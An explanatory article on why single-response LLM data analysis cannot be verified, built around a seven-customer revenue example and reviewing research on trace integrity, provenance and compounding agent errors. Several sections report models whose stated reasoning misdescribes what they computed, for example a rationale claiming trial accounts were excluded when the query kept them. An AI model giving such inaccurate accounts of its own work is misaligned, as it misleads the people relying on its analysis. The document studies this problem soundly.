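# Why conclusions from one-step LLM data analysis cannot be verified, and how such analysis fails

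## What prompt-to-answer analysis is

In prompt-to-answer analysis, a person gives a large language model (LLM) some data and a question and takes its single response as the finding, with no separate record of the evidence or the computation. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The data can be a spreadsheet, a database extract or a stack of reports. The question is in ordinary language, and the response is a sentence or a few paragraphs, often with numbers.

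Prompt-to-answer analysis lets people analyze data without writing code or database queries. Critics object that the response combines things an analyst would normally keep separate, so nobody can check how the conclusion came about.

### A seven-customer example

Suppose a manager wants to know which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The company has seven customers.

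| Customer | Region | Revenue | Status | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 120 | active | paying |
| B | North | 80 | active | paying |
| C | North | 100 | active | paying |
| G | North | 10 | active | trial |
| D | South | 150 | active | paying |
| E | South | 90 | active | paying |
| F | South | 30 | inactive | paying |

The intended answer is South. In the North, A, B and C qualify and average (120 + 80 + 100) / 3 = 100. In the South, D and E qualify and average (150 + 90) / 2 = 120. F and G do not qualify because F is inactive and G is a trial account.

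The evidence is the records behind the answer, here the revenues of A to E and the status and account columns used to exclude F and G. The reasoning is the operations and inferences applied to those records, here two filters, a grouping by region, two averages and a comparison. The conclusion is the resulting claim, "South, at 120 against 100".

Some of the reasoning is interpretation rather than arithmetic, such as deciding that "active" refers to the status column and that each customer counts equally in the average. This is trivial with seven rows but a daily nuisance at OpenAI, which holds about 70,000 datasets. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) quote a colleague in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* who spends "tons of time" working out how near-identical tables differ, since some include logged-out users and others don't.

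### What the model does with the data

A table has two dimensions, but an LLM takes a one-dimensional sequence as input, so software must first write the table out as text, a step called serialisation. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) describes several ways to do this. Markdown puts bars between the cells. HTML wraps each cell in tags, which makes the structure explicit but adds many characters. A template can also turn each row into a sentence, such as "For row 1, the customer is A and the revenue is 120". *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) uses Markdown as the default format in its experiments.

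The prompt consists of the written-out table and the question. The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its reply one token at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. It generates the word "South" the same way as the rest of the sentence. The model may write out intermediate steps first, and current models often do so at length, but those steps are also generated text, and no calculator outside the model adds up the column. The explanation a model writes for its answer is usually called stated reasoning, and it may or may not describe how the model reached that answer.

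Document analysis works much the same way. A short report goes into the prompt in full. For a long collection, a retrieval program may select passages, and the model then receives only those.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, give this kind of exchange a formal description. They write the model's part as (q, M) → r, where a query q goes to a model M and a response r comes back. Everything else falls to the person, who first plans the work:

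π(T, D, E) → P

and then carries it out, using the response as one ingredient:

ε(P, D, E, r) → O

Here T is the task, D the data, E the environment of databases and code interpreters, P the plan and O the finished output. In this notation, the model has no access to E and sees only the part of D that someone has pasted into q. Zhu and colleagues put such systems at Level 1 of a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At Level 1, the person is still supposed to run and check whatever the model suggests. In prompt-to-answer analysis, the person skips the running and checking and treats r as though it were O.

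Experimenters who want to study this in isolation use direct answering, in which the model reads the data and replies without running any code.

### Data agents and pipelines

A data agent is an LLM that works in a loop, writing and running code or database queries and reading the results before it answers. Many people use the term more loosely. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) uses it for any LLM agent whose task is to query, retrieve, transform, join, summarise or act on data. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, complain that the label is now applied to everything from simple database chatbots to products sold as autonomous "AI data scientists". The loop first appears at Level 2 of their version of the six-level scale, where the system can access the databases and the code interpreter itself.

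*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual form of the loop. At step t, the model writes a short thought τₜ and an action αₜ, a piece of code. An interpreter runs the code and returns an observation zₜ = E(αₜ). The model reads the whole history so far and writes the next thought and action, until it stops or reaches the round limit. On the customer table, the code would keep the active paying rows, group them by region and take the mean, and the interpreter would return 100 and 120. The model no longer does the arithmetic, but it still chooses the filters and writes the final sentence.

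Xu and colleagues describe an internal OpenAI agent that runs the loop on a larger scale. One of their test questions is which pairs of pickup and drop-off areas for New York taxis have the widest gap between typical and worst-case travel times, and when. The agent looks for suitable tables, inspects their columns and writes database queries. If a query returns zero rows because of a faulty join (the operation that matches up two tables), the agent looks for the cause and tries again. If a user asks about business growth without giving dates and does not answer a request to clarify, the agent may assume the last seven or thirty days. Each answer comes with links to the query results and a summary of the assumptions and steps. These are part of a trace, the stored record of what a system did, including the data it read, the code it ran, the results and the assumptions.

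Companies now sell such agents as ordinary products. OpenAI began selling a Data agent inside ChatGPT Work on September 10, 2026, without publishing an accuracy benchmark (Kerner, 2026, *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*). Databricks, a rival of OpenAI, released a benchmark for its own agent the same week.

Ordinary chatbots run code for some data questions and answer others directly. OpenAI says in its help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT runs Python for "some data-analysis tasks", and advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide, the chatbot reads the first several rows of an uploaded file to get the column names and data types, then writes and runs code for each question, which users can see through a "View Analysis" option when available. Claude runs code for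 data analysis and non-trivial maths but answers simple arithmetic directly, according to Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation. When it runs code, it returns the commands and their results alongside the text. A chatbot could plausibly answer a question about seven pasted rows with or without running code. In either case, a colleague who receives only the last sentence of the answer, pasted into a slide, has no code to check.

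A pipeline has separate stages whose order people fix in advance, whereas an agent picks its own next step. One stage might extract figures from documents into a table, another might run a predefined query on that table, and a third might have a model write up the result. Each stage leaves an output that someone can inspect.

Mixed designs are common. *Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration* (Guo, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Bosch. Users described their data, entered a question and some domain knowledge, and chose among three machine-written plans. An agent then wrote and ran the code, and the users reviewed the charts, the code and the findings. Nine data scientists from one product team tried both this tool and a plain chat window running on GPT-4. One said the chat window was quick, but that trusting it would mean "actually redoing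 all the work myself". Trust was also a major concern with the staged tool, because participants found its results hard to verify. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that dividing an analysis into stages may not make it easy to check. Luo and colleagues add that errors in multi-stage pipelines can spread and grow unnoticed from one stage to the next.

### What "verifiable" means

A conclusion is verifiable when someone other than its producer can check each step from the data to the claim. Jin and colleagues use nearly the same definition and illustrate it with the claim that third-quarter revenue grew 12.3% year over year. A reader can verify that figure only if the system computed it from the underlying transactions and shows the computation. To verify a judgement such as "growth is healthy", the reader needs to see the premises and how the conclusion follows from them.

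A claim's provenance is the chain linking it to the data and operations that produced it. Jin and colleagues define an exact test for provenance by representing an analysis as a graph, with arrows running from the raw data to computed values and from those values to claims. A conclusion passes if every claim in it can be traced back along the arrows to raw data. An answer can also pass in part, and its grounding rate is the share of its individual claims that a reader can recover from the evidence the system exposes.

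A verifiable conclusion can still be wrong, but verifiability lets someone find the mistake. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their own check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". A misleading description attached to a real computed number would pass, although readers could see the description. A conclusion can also be correct but unverifiable. A bare reply of "South" to the manager's question is correct but gives the manager nothing to check. The manager could redo the sums, but that would be a new analysis, and getting the same answer would not show that the model did the same calculation. For example, averaging all the customers in each region, including trial and inactive accounts, also puts South ahead.

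An unverifiable response can hide a silent error, which is a wrong result that looks normal and gives no sign that anything failed. Xu and colleagues list some silent errors that human analysts also make, including joins that match many rows to many rows and so count things twice, and blank values that nobody handled.

A model's explanation does not make its conclusion verifiable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received a text with numbered sentences and were asked to give the line numbers that supported their answers. Roughly half of the provenance they supplied was not verifiable.

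A more closely related property is reproducibility, which means that the same inputs yield the same output again. LLMs usually choose tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Guo and colleagues found that the resulting inconsistency affected their participants' trust. Without the randomness, the LLM might answer "South" every time, but the reader would know no more about where that answer came from. When the analysis is done in code, a saved script that returns 100 and 120 can be rerun to reproduce the result and read to see how it was calculated. But if the agent is asked the same question afresh, it may write a different script.

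Completeness can be measured by coverage, the share of the records relevant to a question that an analysis used. An average that left out customer E would cover four of the five qualifying customers. Even if every step could be inspected and the arithmetic were correct, a checker would notice the omission only if the trace recorded which rows the system read and the checker knew which rows it should have read. OpenAI warns that a file may upload successfully and still be too large or too badly structured for ChatGPT to analyse in full.

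### Where the criticism comes from

The phrase "Prompt-to-Answer" comes from a vision paper, which argues for a research direction before the results exist. Zhang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) published it as *DataMosaic* in April 2025 and retitled it *DataPuzzle* when they revised it in September 2025. Two of them, Yuyu Luo and Nan Tang, also co-wrote both papers that set out the six-level scale, so the criticism and some of the standard vocabulary come from overlapping groups of researchers.

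The April version lists six problems with using LLMs for data analysis: explainability, accuracy, incomplete data, inconsistent data, data leakage and efficiency. The first three are the subject here because they bear most directly on whether anyone can check a conclusion and on what goes wrong when nobody does. The April version describes detecting missing information as an open problem, because existing checks, such as counting empty cells, overlook omissions that only the context reveals.

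The name "Prompt-to-Answer" comes from the September abstract, which criticizes the practice because people use the LLM as a black box and get the evidence, reasoning and conclusions in "a single, opaque response". The abstract instead proposes cooperating agents with separate jobs, and presents this design as a conceptual framework and a blueprint.

According to the same abstract, the paradigm's results are "brittle, unverifiable, and frequently misleading". "Unverifiable" describes the form of the response, so even a correct answer can be unverifiable. "Brittle" and "frequently misleading" are claims about how often the results go wrong, which have to be established by measurement, and the April version reports no experiments.

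## The argument that a single response cannot be verified

If "unverifiable" describes the form of a response, counting errors cannot settle whether the charge is fair. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMosaic*, do not quite argue for it. Their abstract explains "not verifiable" as "prone to hallucinations and unchecked errors", which mixes how often a model is wrong with whether anyone can tell. With error rates left aside, the argument goes like this:

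1. To check a claim about some data, a person needs a route from the data to the claim that they can inspect.
2. A single response contains only the claim and other text that the same model wrote.
3. Many different computations on the same data lead to the same claim.
4. So nobody can tell from the response alone which computation the model did, and nobody can check the claim from the response alone.

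The argument depends mostly on the point that many computations can produce the same answer. If only one computation could produce "South, at 120", a reader could infer the computation from the answer.

The text accompanying an answer cannot verify it, because the text can itself be wrong without any visible sign. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a written rationale that reports excluding trial accounts when the query that ran included them. A reader would not notice the mismatch without seeing the query. The argument holds as long as such errors are possible, though experiments are needed to determine how often they occur.

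### Wrong computations on the customer table

Here are some ways to get the manager's question about average revenue right or wrong on the seven-customer table.

| Computation | North | South | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended computation | 100 | 120 | South |
| Trial account G left in | 77.5 | 120 | South |
| Totals instead of averages | 300 | 240 | North |
| Inactive customer F left in | 100 | 90 | North |
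| Both F and G left in | 77.5 | 90 | South |
| Medians instead of means | 100 | 120 | South |

Four of the six computations give "South", but the manager asked for only one of those four. A more detailed answer, "South, at 120", would rule out the computation that left in both F and G, and "South, at 120 against 100" would also rule out the one that left in only G. But the medians equal the means in both regions, so two computations would still give that last answer. The model may also have done no such computation, and named South perhaps because the largest figure in the revenue column, 150, belongs to a southern customer.

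If trial account G belonged to the South instead, the correct answer would still be South, by 120 to 100. But a computation that mistakenly included G would average 150, 90 and 10 for the South, which is 83.3, and the answer would be North, by 100 to 83.3. The same mistake gave the right answer on the original table only because G was in the North, which had the lower mean even without it. Comparing medians instead of means can also give the wrong answer. If customer A's revenue rises from 120 to 210, the North's mean becomes 130 and the correct answer becomes North, but the North's median stays at 100, so comparing medians still gives South.

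The original answer, "South", reached with G left in, is correct but has an invalid trace. Dutta and Moharir found other such answers in a small test of one model, and they point out that the same faulty reasoning can give a wrong answer when the data change or someone asks a closely related question. A manager who asks the model the same question every quarter could get several right answers before the first wrong one.

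People who evaluate text-to-SQL systems, which turn ordinary questions into queries in the database language SQL, have run into the same problem. The usual test runs the generated query P and a human-written reference query Q on one test database and passes P if the two results contain the same rows:

P(D_test) = Q(D_test)

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) objects that two different queries can return the same result on one database by coincidence. Its tool instead searches for a database on which the two queries return different results. In the paper's simplest example, one query keeps all records with an ID above 1 and the other keeps those with an ID above 2. If a table holds a single record, whose ID is 2, the first query returns that record and the second returns nothing. No procedure can determine in general whether two queries agree on every possible database, so the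 tool considers only databases whose tables have at most K rows. Moving the trial account to the South is a way of making, by hand, a database on which two queries differ.

In one real case from Klopfenstein and colleagues, the question was how many male patients in a set of medical records had tests between 1995 and 1997 and a diagnosis of Behçet disease but did not stay in hospital. One query counted examinations and the other counted distinct patients, and both returned 2. They would have returned different numbers if a matching patient had had two examinations. When Klopfenstein and colleagues replaced the usual test with theirs, the measured accuracy of ten text-to-SQL systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. Not all of that drop reflects errors by the systems, since the human-written query was often the wrong one, and some questions, including the one about Behçet disease, had two reasonable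 readings.

This method needs both queries. The reader of a single response has neither, only an output.

### Two standards for the missing route

Dutta and Moharir, whose example is almost the same regional revenue question, list seven conditions that a trace should meet and call the set "trace integrity".

| Condition | What it requires | How the customer question could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace records the choices needed to answer the request | Nothing records which filters the system applied |
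| Executable | The trace contains a query, program or structured plan that someone can run or mechanically check | The system stores only a paragraph of explanation |
| Schema-valid | The tables and columns it refers to exist | The query groups by customer region, but the database holds only the sales office |
| Operator-faithful | The operations match the computation the user intended | The query adds up revenue instead of averaging it |
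| Replayable | Running it again on the same data in the same environment gives the same result | The table has since changed and nobody kept a copy |
| Answer-consistent | The final response follows from the computation that ran | The query returns South and the sentence names North |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation, its assumptions and any failure | The system keeps only the final sentence |

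The one-word answer "South" comes with no trace, so nobody can apply these conditions to it. A data agent that wrongly includes the trial account can still meet all but one of them. Its query can name real columns, run without errors, give the same result on a second run and lead to the sentence the manager reads, but it is not operator-faithful. That is the condition a machine is least able to check unaided, because someone has to know what the manager meant. In their experiment, Dutta and Moharir could compare each query with a human-written reference, but a company asking a new question has no such reference.

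The other standard is the graph test from Jin and colleagues, in which every claim must be traceable back along arrows to raw data. An arrow can run from data to a claim, or from one claim to another that follows from it.

On the customer table, the claim "South had the highest average" would rest on two others, "the South averaged 120" and "the North averaged 100". Each of those would rest on a number in the program's memory, and each number would rest on rows of the table. If the model added that South was ahead because of its new sales team, no arrow would connect that claim to the table, so a reader could see that the data didn't support it.

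The trial-account mistake would pass this test. A reader can trace "The North averaged 77.5" to real rows through a real calculation, even though one of those rows should have been excluded. The graph shows where 77.5 came from, but the reader still has to notice the missing filter. Jin and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the evidence supports each claim.

A conclusion can also meet both standards and be false. Suppose customer E cancelled last month and nobody updated the status column. The true average for the South would then be 150, from customer D alone, but a correct query would return 120 with a flawless trace. Dutta and Moharir say that trace integrity does not certify the data as complete, fair or suitable for the decision at hand. Comparing a query with a human-written reference does not help either if the reference is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that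 the reference query for a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level had a badly written filter, though it returned the same birth date as the generated query on the test database.

### Checking by redoing the analysis

According to this argument, nobody can check the claim *from the response alone*, but someone who has the data can still check it by doing their own analysis. Anyone with the seven rows can work out the averages in a minute, and a manager making a single decision may not care whether the model did the same calculation, as long as South really was ahead.

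Someone who redoes an analysis to check it has saved no work by asking the model. The Bosch data scientist complained of this when speaking of "redoing all the work". The checker also needs the data, which a colleague looking at a slide may not have. If the two answers disagree, the checker has little evidence of why. Suppose the manager gets South and the model's answer was North. The model may have used totals or left in the inactive customer, or the manager may have made a mistake. With the model's code, the manager could compare the two analyses filter by filter.

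Some claims are easy to check. If a model reports that rows 14 and 212 of a ledger record the same invoice, a reader only has to look at those two rows, and it hardly matters how the model found them. If the model reports that the ledger contains no duplicates, the reader has to go through all of it. Averages, totals and rankings also require checking every row, since any row could change them. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to "South had the highest average" than to "customer D paid 150".

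A response can also include its full working. For the customer table, it might list A, B and C as the qualifying northern customers and D and E as the southern ones, then give the two sums. A reader can check every line against the table. If the lines are right, the conclusion is justified even if the model reached it some other way, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author came up with it. Text from the same model can therefore be enough to verify the conclusion, if it is complete and the reader checks it.

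This works for seven rows, but with 100,000 the response will normally describe the steps ("I removed trial accounts and averaged the rest") without listing every record and sum. To check the result, a reader has to carry out those steps, so the code would be more useful. Dutta and Moharir suggest that an agent should normally commit to a computation before it reads any values, because a model that has already read them can write a plausible account of a plan that never existed. They did not test whether committing first helps.

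### Human analysts are opaque too

Some philosophers think critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems. They argue that at least some proposals for regulating AI would require more explanation than is necessary or even helpful.

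*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) calls this the "equal opacity argument" and describes one of the experiments behind it. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected, and asked them to justify their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

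Peters replies that people who explain a decision often go on to act in line with the explanation, partly so that others can predict what they will do. An analyst who tells her colleagues that she always excludes trial accounts is then under some pressure to exclude them next time. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this effect, though he claims only that the effect sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than a machine's.

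For data analysis there is a more direct reply. Nobody checks an analysis by looking into the analyst's head. They ask for the spreadsheet.

In 2010, in what became a well-known case in economics, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an average growth rate of −0.1% for advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, recalculated it as 2.2%. They blamed coding errors, the selective exclusion of available data and an unusual way of weighting the averages. One spreadsheet error had left out five countries entirely, according to a London School of Economics blog post, *Reinhart-Rogoff revisited* (2013). Pollin (2014) writes in *Response to Charges on HAP replication of Reinhart/Rogoff* that Reinhart sent Herndon the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique is dated 15 April.

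The critics could see in the spreadsheet which countries were in the average and how much each one counted, so they did not need to know what either economist had been thinking. These were the same sort of choice as counting every customer equally in the manager's question. Readers who had only the published figure were in much the same position as someone told "South, at 120".

The objection is right that a conclusion does not become verifiable because a person produced it. A consultant's slide containing only the word "South" is no easier to verify than a chatbot's reply containing the same word. But this is a reason to ask people for their working too. People who analyse data usually have some, because they need a spreadsheet or a script to get the answer, whereas a model can answer directly without producing either.

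### Judging a black box by its results

People rely on many things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they had good reason to, because it relieved pain. Perhaps the manager can trust a model on the same basis.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a position of this kind, which he calls computational reliabilism. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. He rejects the view that someone must also show how the algorithm arrived at the output and that the person must have reason to accept that account. If he is right, the manager could be justified in believing "South" without seeing any trace.

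But Durán does not think a high score is enough to show reliability. His example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time. Durán argues that this accuracy did not justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. He wants evidence about how people designed, tested and maintained the algorithm, whether its concepts make scientific sense, and whether a competent community has scrutinised it. A manager who pastes a company table into a chatbot is unlikely to have much of this evidence for the question they are asking.

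Even with all that evidence, reliability only gives the manager a reason to act on the response; it doesn't verify it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls such reasons "defeasible reasons", meaning that further information can overturn them. If a model gets 95% of similar questions right, betting on South is sensible, but the manager can't tell from the response whether it is one of the 5% the model gets wrong. That may be good enough for a small decision but probably isn't for an audited account.

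The way people establish the 95% is also a problem. A test that scores only final answers will mark an answer correct even if the model left in the trial account, as long as that account is in the losing region. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model hundreds of versions of the customer table, some with trial accounts in the South. A model that regularly omitted the filter would soon start to fail. Such tests can reveal a good deal about what a model usually does without anyone looking inside it. But a model that applies the filter in one run may omit it in the next, so neither a good record on other tables nor a check of a sample of the system's past answers establishes what the model did on this table.

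For cases with no known answers to test against, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes checking whether a recommendation stays the same when the question is repeated or changed. The procedure, which applies to choices between two options, is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, then reword it or swap the order of the options, then make the situation more specific, and finally change it to a broader or related one. A recommendation that flips in the repeated or reworded versions gets the lowest grade, and one that never flips gets the highest. In tests on 100 prompts, higher grades were associated with more agreement among independent human judges for all seven models, and the association was statistically significant for six.

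Repeating and rewording the prompt is useful for open-ended advice, but it can miss a mistake the model makes every time. A model that always leaves in the trial account will answer "South" on every run, whichever region the prompt mentions first. Vardi and Sedoc themselves distinguish the support for a recommendation from its truth.

### The version that survives

When a response gives a conclusion that depends on many records but does not include the complete working, a reader cannot tell from the response which computation the model did. The reader can still check the conclusion, but only by redoing the analysis from the data. Evidence that the model is generally reliable can make it reasonable to act on the conclusion, but does not verify it.

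The narrower thesis does not imply that the answer is false or likely to be false. It also applies to answers from people, and from data agents when users forward only the final sentence. A recipient who also gets the query can check whether it excludes trial accounts, which takes far less time than repeating the analysis.

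## How failures of explanation, accuracy and coverage combine

Zhang and colleagues list poor explanations, low accuracy and incomplete data as separate problems with LLM data analysis. One analysis can have all three, and each makes the others harder to notice.

### Leaving out customer D

Suppose the model skips one row of the customer table, that of customer D, a paying southern customer with revenue of 150. It makes no further mistakes:

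1. It excludes F as inactive and G as a trial account.
2. It groups A, B and C in the North and E in the South.
3. It averages each region and gets (120 + 80 + 100) / 3 = 100 for the North and 90 / 1 = 90 for the South.
4. It compares the averages and answers "North, at 100 against 90".

The correct answer is South, by 120 to 100. The response mentions only the data the model used, so nothing in it shows that the model skipped a row. The arithmetic is exact, so a reader who reworks it from the same four customers gets the same figures and may trust the answer more. The manager would have gone back to check the table if the average had been an absurd 1,000.

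If the manager then asks how the model got its answer, it may reply that it removed the trial and inactive accounts and averaged the remaining customers in each region. Those are the right filters, so the reply sounds careful. But the model did not average all the remaining customers, and a manager without the table can't tell. If the reply gave the counts, three customers in the North and one in the South, someone who knew the southern accounts might notice that some were missing.

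Running code does not help if D is already missing. A query that matches customers to a list of regions can drop D without an error message when D is not on the list, and it will then compute 100 and 90 correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in long agent runs. An early mistake, such as a missing filter, gets into an intermediate table, later steps reuse the table as if it were correct, and the output is "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

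Leaving out any of the other qualifying customers would have done less harm.

| Customer left out | North | South | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 120 | South |
| B | 110 | 120 | South |
| C | 100 | 120 | South |
| D | 100 | 90 | North |
| E | 100 | 150 | South |

Coverage is four out of five in every row. A manager who learned that the analysis had 80% coverage would still not know whether the answer was right.

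### A model of undetected errors

Suppose an analysis has n steps, such as reading the records, filtering them, averaging and comparing. Each step goes wrong with probability p. A checker catches each error with probability d and rejects the analysis if it catches any. Each step can be right (probability 1 − p), wrong and caught (pd), or wrong and missed (p(1 − d)).

The checker accepts the analysis if there is no caught error at any step, which has probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. The analysis is right at every step with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Subtracting gives the chance of accepting a wrong analysis:

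(1 − pd)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the results are:

| Chance of catching each error (d) | Wrong and accepted, 4 steps | Wrong and accepted, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| 0.2 | 14.6% | 45.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 8.4% |

In all the four-step cases, 18.5% of analyses contain an error, and d determines how many of those the reader accepts. Hiding the steps mainly lowers d. The model makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone keeps a trace, but a reader who sees only the last sentence can do little more than ask whether the number looks plausible. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as a result, readers accept about four times as many wrong analyses. For a reader who checks nothing, p would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% to bring the risk of accepting a wrong analysis down to 3.5%.

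These values of p and d are illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how often people catch errors. Using a single d for all steps is also too optimistic, because someone who sees the four customers and the sums will catch nearly every arithmetic slip but almost no skipped rows. If d is 0 for reading the records and 0.8 for the other three steps, the chance of accepting a wrong analysis is 7.0%, twice the chance when the checker could inspect every step equally well.

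### Measurements over long tasks

The worry that small errors multiply predates data agents. Yann LeCun made a version of the argument about LLMs in 2023. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) recounts earlier research on a "compositionality gap", in which systems got most parts of a task right but still failed the whole. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time on TravelPlanner, a 2024 test of trip planning. These results are old, but recent experiments measure more directly how errors accumulate.

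*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) begins with the same multiplication. If a model gets each step right with probability a, independently, and never corrects itself, its chance of getting every step right falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(a) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy lets the model complete a much longer task with the same chance of success.

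The experiment resembles adding up a column. The model got a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

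The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models answering directly failed beyond six. Writing out steps can therefore also lower p, even if the user never sees them.

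These were 2025 models, and p for plain addition is probably tiny in today's strongest models. The task leaves out the harder part of the manager's question, deciding what to add.

*Within-task hazards* (Zhao, 2026) is a direct test of whether p stays constant.

Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. A longer customer table might likewise raise p at each step, even if the question needs no more steps.

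Zhao also shows why we can't infer how p changes within a task from success rates on tasks of different lengths. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, and concluded in 2026 that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve of success rate against task length.

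Current models still fail many longer tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 tasks in real software environments, most with six segments that each depended on the one before. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a segment 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, 47% and 16% of their runs succeeded throughout. These figures don't show that errors are independent, because the segment averages are geometric means, and raising them to the sixth power gives roughly the overall share by construction.

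*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the independence formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, with 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The mean over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is higher than the predicted 34% or so. Averaging strong and weak models together explains some of that gap, but the formula is clearly a rough guide.

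### Errors that depend on one another

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Errors therefore cluster. For a given total number of errors, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, but a run that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

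Errors can also cancel. If the model skips customer D and leaves in the northern trial account G, the averages are 77.5 for the North and 90 for the South, and the answer is South again. The formula counts this analysis as wrong, so it overstates how often the final answer is wrong.

Correlation between the analyst's errors and the checker's is more dangerous. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for it. If a step is wrong with probability p, the checker lapses with probability q, and the correlation between the two is ρ, the chance of a missed error is

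pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the analyst gets a step wrong with probability p = 0.05 and the checker lapses with probability q = 0.2, independence means that both happen on 1% of steps. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 3.6%, because the checker lapses more often on the steps the analyst gets wrong. The checker still lapses on a fifth of all steps but catches only 28% of the errors, down from 80%. Over four steps, the chance of accepting a wrong analysis rises from 3.5% to 13.1%. A second model that reads the same table with D missing is an extreme case of this correlation.

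In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) deliberately produced shared faults of this sort. They let data agents query small tables but secretly changed what the tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The original tables stayed correct and available. On 118 tasks, the agents' success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. Simply trying again helped when only the first result was false. When later results could be false too, some agents checked their answer and still adopted the wrong one.

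### Later corrections and hand-offs

The formula treats every missed error as permanent, but an agent may later notice and repair one. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When the mistake caused no visible failure, agents caught it in only about one run in seven.

Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. In the 102 runs on bioinformatics data, the closest to the manager's problem, agents were bad at both noticing and fixing mistakes. If an analysis skips a customer, no test fails unless someone has written one that counts the rows.

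Agents may also have the necessary evidence and ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence and succeed.

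Wang and colleagues also model runs that can recover. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are clean if recovery is impossible, and about 60% are clean if a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows how much long tasks depend on finding errors before the end.

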